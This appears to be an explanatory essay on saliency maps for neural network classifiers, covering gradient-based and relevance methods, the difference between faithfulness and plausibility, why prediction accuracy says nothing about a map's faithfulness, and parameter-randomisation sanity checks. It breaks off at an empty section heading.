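# Why prediction accuracy alone cannot establish that a saliency explanation reflects a model's reasoning

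## What is a saliency explanation, and when is it faithful to the model?

A saliency explanation scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a model's prediction. The parts are words in a sentence or, usually, pixels in an image. For an image, software displays the scores as a second picture that is brighter where the scores are higher. The set of scores is called a saliency map, and the procedure that computes it from a model and an input is called a saliency method. Researchers developed most of the common methods between 2013 and 2017 to understand neural networks that classified images well but whose inner workings were hard to describe. Proposed uses include finding faults in a network and showing a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

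### A classifier and its scores

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) presented their method using a photograph of a cat and a dog. They fed the photograph to VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, here 1,000, including "boxer" (the breed of dog) and "tiger cat". VGG-16 works in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds the results together with a constant called a bias. Most layers then replace any negative total with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

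The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. Write $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on input $x$. A final step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{S_k(x)}}$$

VGG-16 gives "boxer" a probability of 0.40 on the cat-and-dog photograph. Most saliency methods start from the logit rather than the probability, since the probability of "boxer" can rise just because the logits of other classes fall.

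Prediction accuracy is the share of test examples for which the model's top-scoring class is correct. VGG-16, for example, correctly classifies 69.62% of ImageNet's validation images. Computing this figure requires only the network's top class and the correct label for each image.

### How the methods compute their scores

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arrived at the gradient map by way of a simpler model. If the boxer logit were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel counts. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives:

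$$\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The score estimates how fast the boxer logit changes as pixel $i$ changes slightly and the other pixels stay fixed. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest across the colour channels. The score applies only to small changes in the photograph, so it does not show how the logit would change if the dog were removed.

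Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's own value gives *gradient times input*:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero. It estimates how much the logit would fall if the pixel were set to zero, assuming the slope at the photograph stayed constant all the way down.

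Often the slope does not stay the same. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although $x$ accounts for the whole output. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, picks a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

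$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the change in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. Each score is therefore one pixel's share of the difference in output between the photograph and a black image. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points along the path comes within 5% of the integral.

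*Guided backpropagation* alters the computation of the gradient itself. Software finds a gradient by working backwards from the logit, layer by layer. Suppose a ReLU received the value $z$ on the way forward, and the gradient $R_{\text{out}}$ reaches it on the way back. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets the ordinary rule beside the guided one:

$$\text{ordinary: } R_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{1}_{z>0} \cdot R_{\text{out}} \qquad \text{guided: } R_{\text{in}} = \text{ReLU}(\mathbb{1}_{z>0} \cdot R_{\text{out}})$$

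The guided rule also discards every negative gradient, in order to show only the parts of the image that raise the class score. The resulting maps are very sharp. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), who introduced the method in *Striving for Simplicity*, note that the result is not a true gradient. On the cat-and-dog photograph, the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical.

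*Grad-CAM* gives up sharpness to separate the classes. It works from the last convolutional layer, a layer whose outputs still keep the spatial layout of the image, in a stack of grids called feature maps. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, and $Z$ for the number of cells. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted maps:

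$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

For VGG-16, the result is a coarse 14 by 14 grid, stretched to cover the photograph. Cells with high values mark regions whose features raise the class's logit. The "tiger cat" map covers the cat and leaves out the dog, and the "boxer" map does the reverse. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

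*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) treats the output as a fixed quantity and divides it up. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total "relevance" to stay constant from layer to layer, from the output down to the pixels. One rule that meets the requirement splits the relevance $R_k$ of a unit $k$ among the units feeding it, in proportion to what each contributed:

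$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to $k$. A pixel's final score, which can be positive or negative, is its share of the logit. Other rules meet the same requirement but produce different maps, so LRP is a family of methods. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that if the denominator includes the bias, LRP on a ReLU network reduces to gradient times input.

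So "how much each pixel mattered" can mean a local slope, a share of a difference or a share of a total, among other things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that all of them rely on assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

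### Faithfulness and plausibility

When saliency maps disagree this much, how convincing a map looks doesn't show whether it is right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that judging an explanation by how it looks confuses two properties. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. The distinction is still standard. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) draws it in the same terms and calls faithfulness an open validation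 problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the indirect measures can disagree.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. If people could check a map against the model's actual process, they would already understand the model and would not need the map. They can only check whether the map agrees with their own idea of how to do the task. Human-made labels introduce the same bias, because they record what the model *should* have used.

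Much of the early evidence for saliency maps was of this kind. Simonyan and colleagues expected the highest-scoring pixels to coincide with the object, and entered their maps in a contest for locating objects. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) observes that researchers at this stage compared methods mainly by eye, without guarantees about how well the maps matched the model's "reasoning".

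A saliency map can highlight the dog for reasons that have little to do with the classifier. A method that responds to outlines will trace the dog whatever network it is applied to. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrated this with an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. The edge detector's output closely resembled some saliency maps. The paper then tested the saliency methods by randomising the networks' weights.

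Conversely, a faithful map may miss the object, because the network may rely on something else. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. Their maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the classifier was mistaking female doctors for nurses. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. These maps would have scored badly if judged by their overlap with, say, a stethoscope. When a map does look strange, it is hard to tell whether the model or the saliency method is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues could find no empirical test that separated the two, so they turned to axioms.

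Selvaraju and colleagues altered the cat-and-dog photograph imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They took this as a sign that the method is robust, and it may be. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so we can infer that the airliner logit was about 46 above the boxer logit, but not how far the boxer logit itself had moved. An unchanged map for "boxer" could therefore be correct. But anyone shown the highlighted dog would think it explained a prediction of "dog", when the network had predicted "airliner".

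Plausibility can even increase with accuracy. In the same work, 54 online workers compared maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on images that both had classified correctly. From the maps alone, the workers tended to rate VGG-16 as more reliable. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that shows why results like this do not establish faithfulness. It highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn from the maps when to trust the classifier, even though every map would be unfaithful.

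### Function and mechanism

"The process by which the model reached its prediction" is ambiguous. A saliency map could be faithful to the model's *function*, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs, or to its *mechanism*, which is the internal computation that carries out that mapping. For example, two programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ have the same function, but their mechanisms differ if one loops through the numbers and the other computes $n(n+1)/2$.

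Sundararajan and colleagues built a pair of tiny networks of this sort:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The network $f$ subtracts 1 after the first ReLU, and $g$ subtracts it before. When $x_1$ is at least 1 this makes no difference, and when $x_1$ is smaller both outputs are zero, so the two agree on every input. At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ both output 1. Working the formulas through at that point, with a baseline of zero, gives these scores for $(x_1, x_2)$:

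| Saliency method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| LRP, bias left out of the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

Guided backpropagation gives $x_2$ a score of zero although raising $x_2$ lowers the output, so here it misdescribes even the function. The first three methods give $f$ and $g$ the same scores by design. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that any two networks with equal outputs on all inputs should get equal scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that the scores may otherwise carry information about the architecture. That information is noise to someone studying the function,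 but it is what someone studying the mechanism wants. The LRP scores would hardly help them, though, because nobody could tell from (2, −1) that the subtraction comes first.

An input-level map is therefore, at best, evidence about the function the model computes. It can indicate which pixels the output depends on, either near this image or relative to that baseline. Grad-CAM is a partial exception because it uses an internal layer, but it also highlights regions of the image without showing what the layers do with them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

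Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They call this the Model Assumption, and they report it without defending it. Taken literally, it implies that $f$ and $g$ reason alike, and that the two adding programs do too. That may not matter for $f$ and $g$, which differ only trivially, but models with the same outputs can compute them in arbitrarily different ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises the same difficulty about the substitute models that researchers train to imitate a network and then study in its place. If two mechanisms always give the same output, they get the same faithfulness score on any test that looks only at outputs.

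Readers easily move from claims about a model's function to claims about its mechanism, and the literature encourages them to. Bach and colleagues recommend their heatmaps as a way to "verify the reasoning of the system". Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The network had good accuracy on several validation sets. The scores were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, positive around the rim and negative inside, and the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. They suggested that retina specialists might use such maps to build trust in the network's predictions. A specialist would naturally infer from the network's accuracy and the map's sensible appearance that the map shows the network's reasons.

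## Why does a model's accuracy not vouch for its explanation?

The specialist's inference fails because accuracy carries no information about the map. For $N$ test examples with inputs $x^{(i)}$ and correct labels $y^{(i)}$, accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_c S_c(x^{(i)}) = y^{(i)}\Big]$$

The formula for accuracy has no term for a saliency map. The methods described above work on a trained model without changing its weights, so the model's predictions are the same whichever method is applied. VGG-16 scores 69.62% on ImageNet whether its users explain it with integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or random noise laid over the photograph. The noise contains no information about VGG-16, so the accuracy figure cannot help anyone distinguish a good explanation method from a useless one.

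Accuracy could still be indirect evidence for a saliency map if it narrowed down what the model does enough that only one map could be right, or if saliency methods generally worked better on more accurate models. Both claims need separate evidence, and there is little for either.

### Three models that agree on all the data

Suppose a hospital takes each patient's temperature with two thermometers, and in all its records the two readings agree. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the readings, in degrees above normal. Three linear models each compute a score and predict a fever when the score exceeds 1:

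| Model | Score | Gradient | Score at (3, 3) | Score at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| B | $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| C | $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | (½, ½) | 3 | 1.5 |

The three models give every patient in the records the same score, so they have the same accuracy, even if that accuracy is 100%. But if thermometer 2 breaks and reads 0 for a patient who is three degrees too warm, A and C still predict a fever and B does not. A, B and C compute different functions that agree on the data, unlike the networks $f$ and $g$ in the previous section, which computed the same function by different steps.

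The gradient describes each of these models correctly. A saliency method that just returns the size of the inputs would produce the map (3, 3) for all three models when a patient's readings are (3, 3). Because the models use the thermometers differently, that map misdescribes at least two of them. The accuracy figures do not reveal this.

More records of the same kind would not help, because the two readings are equal in every record and the models differ only when $x_1 \neq x_2$. A gradient estimates how the output changes when $x_1$ changes and $x_2$ stays fixed, which makes the readings unequal. Far more than three models also fit the records. For example, $10x_1 - 9x_2$ agrees with the others on every record, but its gradient is (10, −9), so in that model a high reading on thermometer 2 counts heavily against a fever.

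Real data rarely contain exact copies of a feature, but they often contain features that can replace one another. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites a comparison by Bontonou and colleagues on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large archive of tumour data. Different types of classifier reached similar accuracy but ranked substantially different genes highest. Classifiers could also be about as accurate using lower-ranked genes, which suggests that many genes carry overlapping information about the tumour.

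### The same probabilities from different logits

With the thermometers, unusual inputs would reveal which model is which. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, describe a case in which no input would, as long as the tester looks only at probabilities. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The softmax cancels it:

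$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_k e^{S_k(x)}} = P_c(x)$$

Every probability stays the same on every input, so the accuracy on any test set does too. But the gradient of the logit changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything.

Take a classifier with two pixels and two classes. Its boxer logit is $2x_1$ and its tiger-cat logit is 0, so only pixel 1 affects the prediction. Then add $g(x) = 3x_2 - 2x_1$ to both logits. At the input (1, 1) the two versions compare as follows:

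| | Original | After adding $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Boxer logit | $2x_1$ | $3x_2$ |
| Tiger-cat logit | 0 | $3x_2 - 2x_1$ |
| Probability of "boxer" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the boxer logit | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Gradient of the log-probability of "boxer" | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) |

After the change, the logit's gradient assigns all the importance to pixel 2 and none to pixel 1, even though only pixel 1 affects the probabilities. The gradient still describes the boxer logit correctly, but it misdescribes the prediction, which depends on the *difference* between the logits. Training does little to prevent this, since the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities.

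*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect in a full-sized network, a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. After a change to the network that left its output probabilities the same, heatmaps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whatever class the network assigned. Heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change.

The obvious reply is to take gradients of log-probabilities instead, as in the last row of the table. For class $c$ that gradient is

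$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

Because the probabilities sum to one, adding $g$ to the logits adds $\nabla g$ to both terms on the right, and the two additions cancel. So the reply solves this particular problem. In practice, the choice between probabilities and their logarithms seems to matter little. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) tried both, mainly with Grad-CAM, and with few exceptions found no noticeable difference.

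Two networks could make almost identical predictions and still have very different saliency maps, unless something keeps the networks smooth. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, fast-oscillating wave, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the chosen class. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. Confident predictions can also make the gradient very small. If pixel 1 in the example rises to 5, the log-probability's gradient falls to about 0.00009, although pixel 1 is still the only pixel that matters. Random variation from training could easily obscure a gradient that small.

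Even the way an image's pixels are encoded can change a saliency map without changing the prediction. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits, one that takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and one that takes values from −1 to 0. The networks give identical outputs for the same picture. Their gradients are also identical, but gradient times input differs because a white pixel is 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second. Integrated gradients also differ if the baseline is zero, but they match if the baseline is a black image.

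### Equally accurate models trained separately

These examples were constructed, and ordinary training might not produce them. But in 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this literature, reports that such models often give conflicting scores to the same features.

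Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured how much of the conflict comes from chance events in training. They trained pools of 100 networks, using the same architecture and training data within each pool. In some pools, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. In others, they differed in the order of the training examples, in dropout (which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step), or in all three. The accuracies were very close. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks that differed only in their starting weights averaged 86.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes, they averaged 93.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

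For up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two networks of near-equal accuracy predicted different classes. Apicella and colleagues therefore compared explanations only between pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. They computed saliency maps with four methods, including integrated gradients and LRP, and measured the share of highest-scoring features that each pair of maps had in common. Different starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap on tabular data, while the source of randomness mattered less on images.

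The researchers included only networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best in the pool, and varied that margin from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. If accuracy constrained the saliency maps, a smaller margin should have made them more alike, but the overlap between maps hardly changed on either image collection.

Two such maps may differ for either of two reasons. The networks may use different parts of the input, as models A and B do, in which case both maps could be faithful. Or the networks may work in much the same way, and the saliency method may be unstable. Apicella and colleagues therefore warn that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms. Either way, accuracy doesn't show which parts of the input a network uses or whether the saliency method is stable.

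Changing a model's architecture can alter its saliency maps more than changing its starting weights. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used six existing image networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They kept each network fixed and trained a small additional network on top of it ten times, using 1,367 pictures that 25 people had rated. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Maps from repeated trainings of one architecture were typically similar, but this is limited evidence of stability because only the added network could vary. Maps from different architectures generally agreed weakly, even when the architectures predicted the ratings about equally well.

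The same thing happens outside image recognition. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained models to predict what a car will do from the positions and movements of the objects around it. All 100 of their decision-tree models performed within 2% of one another, and 32 of their 116 neural networks came within 5% of the best. Within both groups, the importance of each feature differed significantly between models. Spieker and colleagues suspect that the ambiguity comes from the problem itself and not just from the type of model. They also describe an earlier experiment by Müller and colleagues (2023), who trained models from different starting weights until they gave exactly the same outputs on the data. As in the hypothetical thermometer example, the explanations still differed significantly.

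Researchers have also trained models to keep their accuracy while producing saliency maps chosen in advance. Sarpong and Commey count this among the well-documented weaknesses of saliency methods.

### Do better models have better maps?

Equally accurate models can produce different saliency maps, but more accurate models might still produce better maps on average. To check this, researchers need to score the maps using a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy.

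Srinivas and Fleuret compared four versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ordinary version was the most accurate, at 78.01%. A version trained with a penalty on large gradients reached 76.60%. A third version, trained so that its logits better captured what images of each class typically look like, reached 72.20%, and a fourth, trained to capture this less well, reached 74.87%. Srinivas and Fleuret then took the pixels that each version's saliency map ranked as least important and replaced them with the image's average colour. If the ranking is right, the network should still classify the altered image correctly.

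The maps of the 76.60% and 72.20% versions did best on this test, and those of the 74.87% version did worst. The least accurate network had better maps than the most accurate one. Part of the advantage could have come from the networks rather than the maps, since some networks may cope better with damaged images. So Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test, using the ordinary network for all the classifying and taking only the maps from the four versions. The order at the top and bottom was the same, and maps from two other networks beat the ordinary network's own. They conclude that logit gradients largely reflect what images of a class look like, and reflect less of how the network tells one class from another.

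Model size is also relevant, because developers often make models larger to make them more accurate. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 image models from three families, with 7 million to 303 million parameters. They trained each model three times on each of three collections: chest X-rays of COVID patients, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays showing pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In all three collections, people had outlined the relevant region of each image, and the researchers checked whether maps from five saliency methods fell inside the outline.

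If the outlined region contains 1,000 pixels, their main measure, Relevance Rank Accuracy, is the share of the map's 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the outline. Random scores would on average give a value equal to the region's share of the image. Cedro and Chlebus measured the models' performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Like accuracy, AUC depends only on the model's outputs and the labels.

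| Images | Region's share of the image | AUC across models | Relevance Rank Accuracy across models and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID X-rays | 18.1% | 0.98–1.00 | 0.20–0.38 |
| Pets | 29.7% | 0.85–1.00 | 0.29–0.46 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 1.4% | 0.77–0.87 | 0.01–0.03 |

On the pet photographs, all but one of the models had an AUC of at least 0.98, but their plain gradient maps scored only 0.32 to 0.37, compared with about 0.30 for random scores. The best map score, 0.46, came from Grad-CAM on a mid-sized network pretrained on ImageNet.

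To isolate the effect of size, the researchers ran 90 statistical comparisons within the three families, one for each combination of family, image collection, saliency method and measure. In 48 comparisons, they found no significant difference between sizes. In 31, the sizes differed significantly, but a smaller model matched or beat the largest. The largest model did best in the remaining 11 (12%), and most of the differences were negligible or small.

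This is good evidence that a larger model does not reliably produce maps that fit the outlines better. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because nearly all the models were close to perfect on two of the collections, so their accuracy varied little. It also concerns localisation rather than faithfulness. If a network relies on a marking at the edge of an X-ray, a faithful map would score close to zero, while an edge detector might score reasonably well on a sharply outlined pet.

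The pneumothorax scores are hard to interpret for this reason. An AUC of 0.87 is compatible with three explanations of them. The networks may have relied on something outside the collapsed lung, the explanation Cedro and Chlebus lean toward. The maps may have been wrong about networks that did rely on the lung. Or the regions, at 1.4% of the image, may be so small that a map can miss them by a few pixels and get no credit.

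### Accuracy and real structure

A defender of accuracy could argue more modestly that a network must have found some real structure in the data if it gets 93% of Fashion-MNIST right, where guessing would get 10%. On this view, a saliency map of that network should also show something real.

The premise is correct, because luck cannot produce such high accuracy on 10,000 test images. The network's predictions must depend on features that correlate with the labels, at least in data of this kind. But models A, B and C have all found real structure too, and we cannot tell from their accuracy alone which thermometer each one uses. The classifier that mistook female doctors for nurses had also learned a real pattern in its pictures, but one that nobody wanted it to use.

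Re Depaolini and Hasson found a less obvious case. In their data, people's ratings of a picture's authenticity correlated at 0.84 with their ratings of its technical quality, so a model can predict authenticity fairly well by tracking quality. The two VGG networks predicted authenticity with correlations of 0.54 and 0.56, better than two of the other four architectures. The researchers then checked how much of that correlation remained after controlling for quality, and concluded that the VGG networks had mainly been tracking quality.

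They could find this out because they had separate ratings of quality, and the two ratings did not always agree. As with the thermometers, telling the two features apart required cases where they did not occur together. Researchers can sometimes create such cases by planting features of their own in the data. The saliency maps could not have settled the question, because a map that highlighted a badly drawn hand would fit a network that responds to poor quality just as well as one that responds to signs of fakery.

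## What happens to saliency maps when the trained weights are destroyed?

Researchers can test whether a saliency method reflects what a network has learned by applying it to two networks that are known to work differently and comparing the maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues compared a trained network with a copy whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The copy has the same architecture but retains nothing learned in training, and its predictions are no better than guesses. If a saliency method produces the same map for both networks, that map contains no information about what the trained network learned.

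This comparison is usually called the parameter randomisation test. It measures how similar $M(x; \theta)$, the map that a method produces for input $x$ from a network with weights $\theta$, is to $M(x; \tilde\theta)$, the map it produces after the weights are randomised to $\tilde\theta$.

### Randomising a network in stages

Adebayo and colleagues randomised their networks in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the output layer first, then each layer below it in turn, until no trained weights remained. In layer-by-layer randomisation, they randomised a single layer and left the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer alone.

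For ImageNet they used Inception v3, a classifier whose five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 93.9% of the test images (its top-5 accuracy). Inception v3 consists of blocks that each contain filters of several sizes. At each of the cascade's 17 stages, the researchers replaced a block's weights and biases, along with the values that rescale its outputs.

They also tested two small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST. On the MNIST test digits, the convolutional network was 99.2% accurate and the fully connected network was 98.7% accurate. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

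The first stage of a cascade randomizes the last layer, which in Inception v3 combines the features found by earlier layers into 1,000 logits. The features stay intact, but each logit becomes an arbitrary mixture of them, so accuracy should fall to about one in 1,000. A map that explains the "boxer" logit should therefore change, even though the filters that respond to fur and ears are still in place. For earlier layers, the right result is less obvious, because some networks lose hardly any accuracy when certain layers receive random weights.

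### Measuring how much a map changes

Since people can easily misjudge how similar two maps are, Adebayo and colleagues also used four numerical measures:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with signs | The order of the pixels from the most negative score to the most positive |
| Rank correlation without signs | The order of the pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring plus and minus |
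| SSIM (structural similarity index) | The brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches |
| HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) | The directions of the edges in each small square of the map |

All four measures equal 1 for identical maps. To check that they are close to 0 for unrelated maps, the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images to random noise. The averages were all within 0.002 of zero.

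Rank correlations computed with and without the scores' signs can differ widely. Suppose a method gives four pixels the scores (5, −4, 3, −2) before randomisation and (5, 4, −3, −2) afterwards. The correlation is 1 without signs, because each score keeps its size, but only 0.2 with signs. Maps that show only the size of the scores look identical before and after randomisation, although two of the four pixels have switched between supporting the class and counting against it.

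A badly chosen similarity measure can hide a large change in a saliency map. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a method whose maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means that the scores are in the same proportions. But the rank correlation was negative, and the top tenth of the pixels overlapped by 10.9%, about the level expected by chance. Cosine similarity was misleading because the maps were smooth and had no negative scores. Two maps with nearly equal positive scores everywhere have a cosine similarity close to 1, however differently they rank the pixels.

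### Which maps changed

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially as the weights of Inception v3 were randomized layer by layer from the top down. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, even after the higher layers had lost all their trained weights.

The same happened with a medical network, an Inception v4 trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map produced by a copy with completely random weights. A doctor using such a map to check an age estimate would see almost the same picture if the network had never been trained.

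Guided backpropagation's ReLU rule, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, seems to be responsible. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the method to three networks that find and label objects in photographs. One of them, EfficientDet-D0, has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation works like the plain gradient, and its maps turned to noise after randomisation. On Faster R-CNN, an older detector, the randomised maps showed a checkerboard pattern, and SSIM remained high because the pattern resembled the original map.

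Padmanabhan and colleagues also scored the changes by eye on 15 detections, with higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 1 on Faster R-CNN. The two detectors performed about equally well, with mean average precision, a standard measure for detectors, of 53.0% and 54.4% on different test sets. Their performance therefore did not indicate that guided backpropagation would be much less sensitive to the weights of Faster R-CNN. The result of a randomisation test applies to a method on a particular network. It may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues this from tasks on which guided backpropagation does as well as the plain gradient.

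Because Guided Grad-CAM takes nearly all its fine detail from a guided backpropagation map, it barely changes either.

After randomisation, maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of the object, but the signs of their scores were scrambled. The rank correlation between the original and randomised maps therefore stayed well above zero when signs were ignored, but fell sharply when they were included. These maps do depend on the trained weights, but people would notice this only if the display distinguished positive scores from negative ones. LRP can behave similarly. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), the shape of a bird is still visible in LRP maps after several blocks of VGG-16 have been randomised.

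### Training on shuffled labels

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images, so that one picture of a 3 might be labelled 7 and another 0. They trained networks on these labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%, which the networks could reach only by memorising the label of each picture. Accuracy on test images was at chance, about 10% for ten classes.

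A network trained on the correct labels also exceeds 95% accuracy on its training images, but the two networks cannot be making their predictions in the same way. The network trained on correct labels has learned how the shapes of digits relate to their names, while the other has memorized a long list of arbitrary pairs of images and labels. A faithful saliency method should normally produce different maps for the two networks.

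Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed this test too. With gradient times input, the outline of the digit again remained visible. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, a map from a network trained on shuffled labels still clearly shows a 3. A viewer would probably conclude that the network recognises a 3 by its strokes, but the strokes have no connection with the labels this network was trained on.

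Test accuracy distinguishes these two networks, so this experiment is evidence only against relying on *training* accuracy. But a network's test accuracy does not depend on the saliency method, so it cannot show whether the maps are any good.

### Why the outline of the input survives

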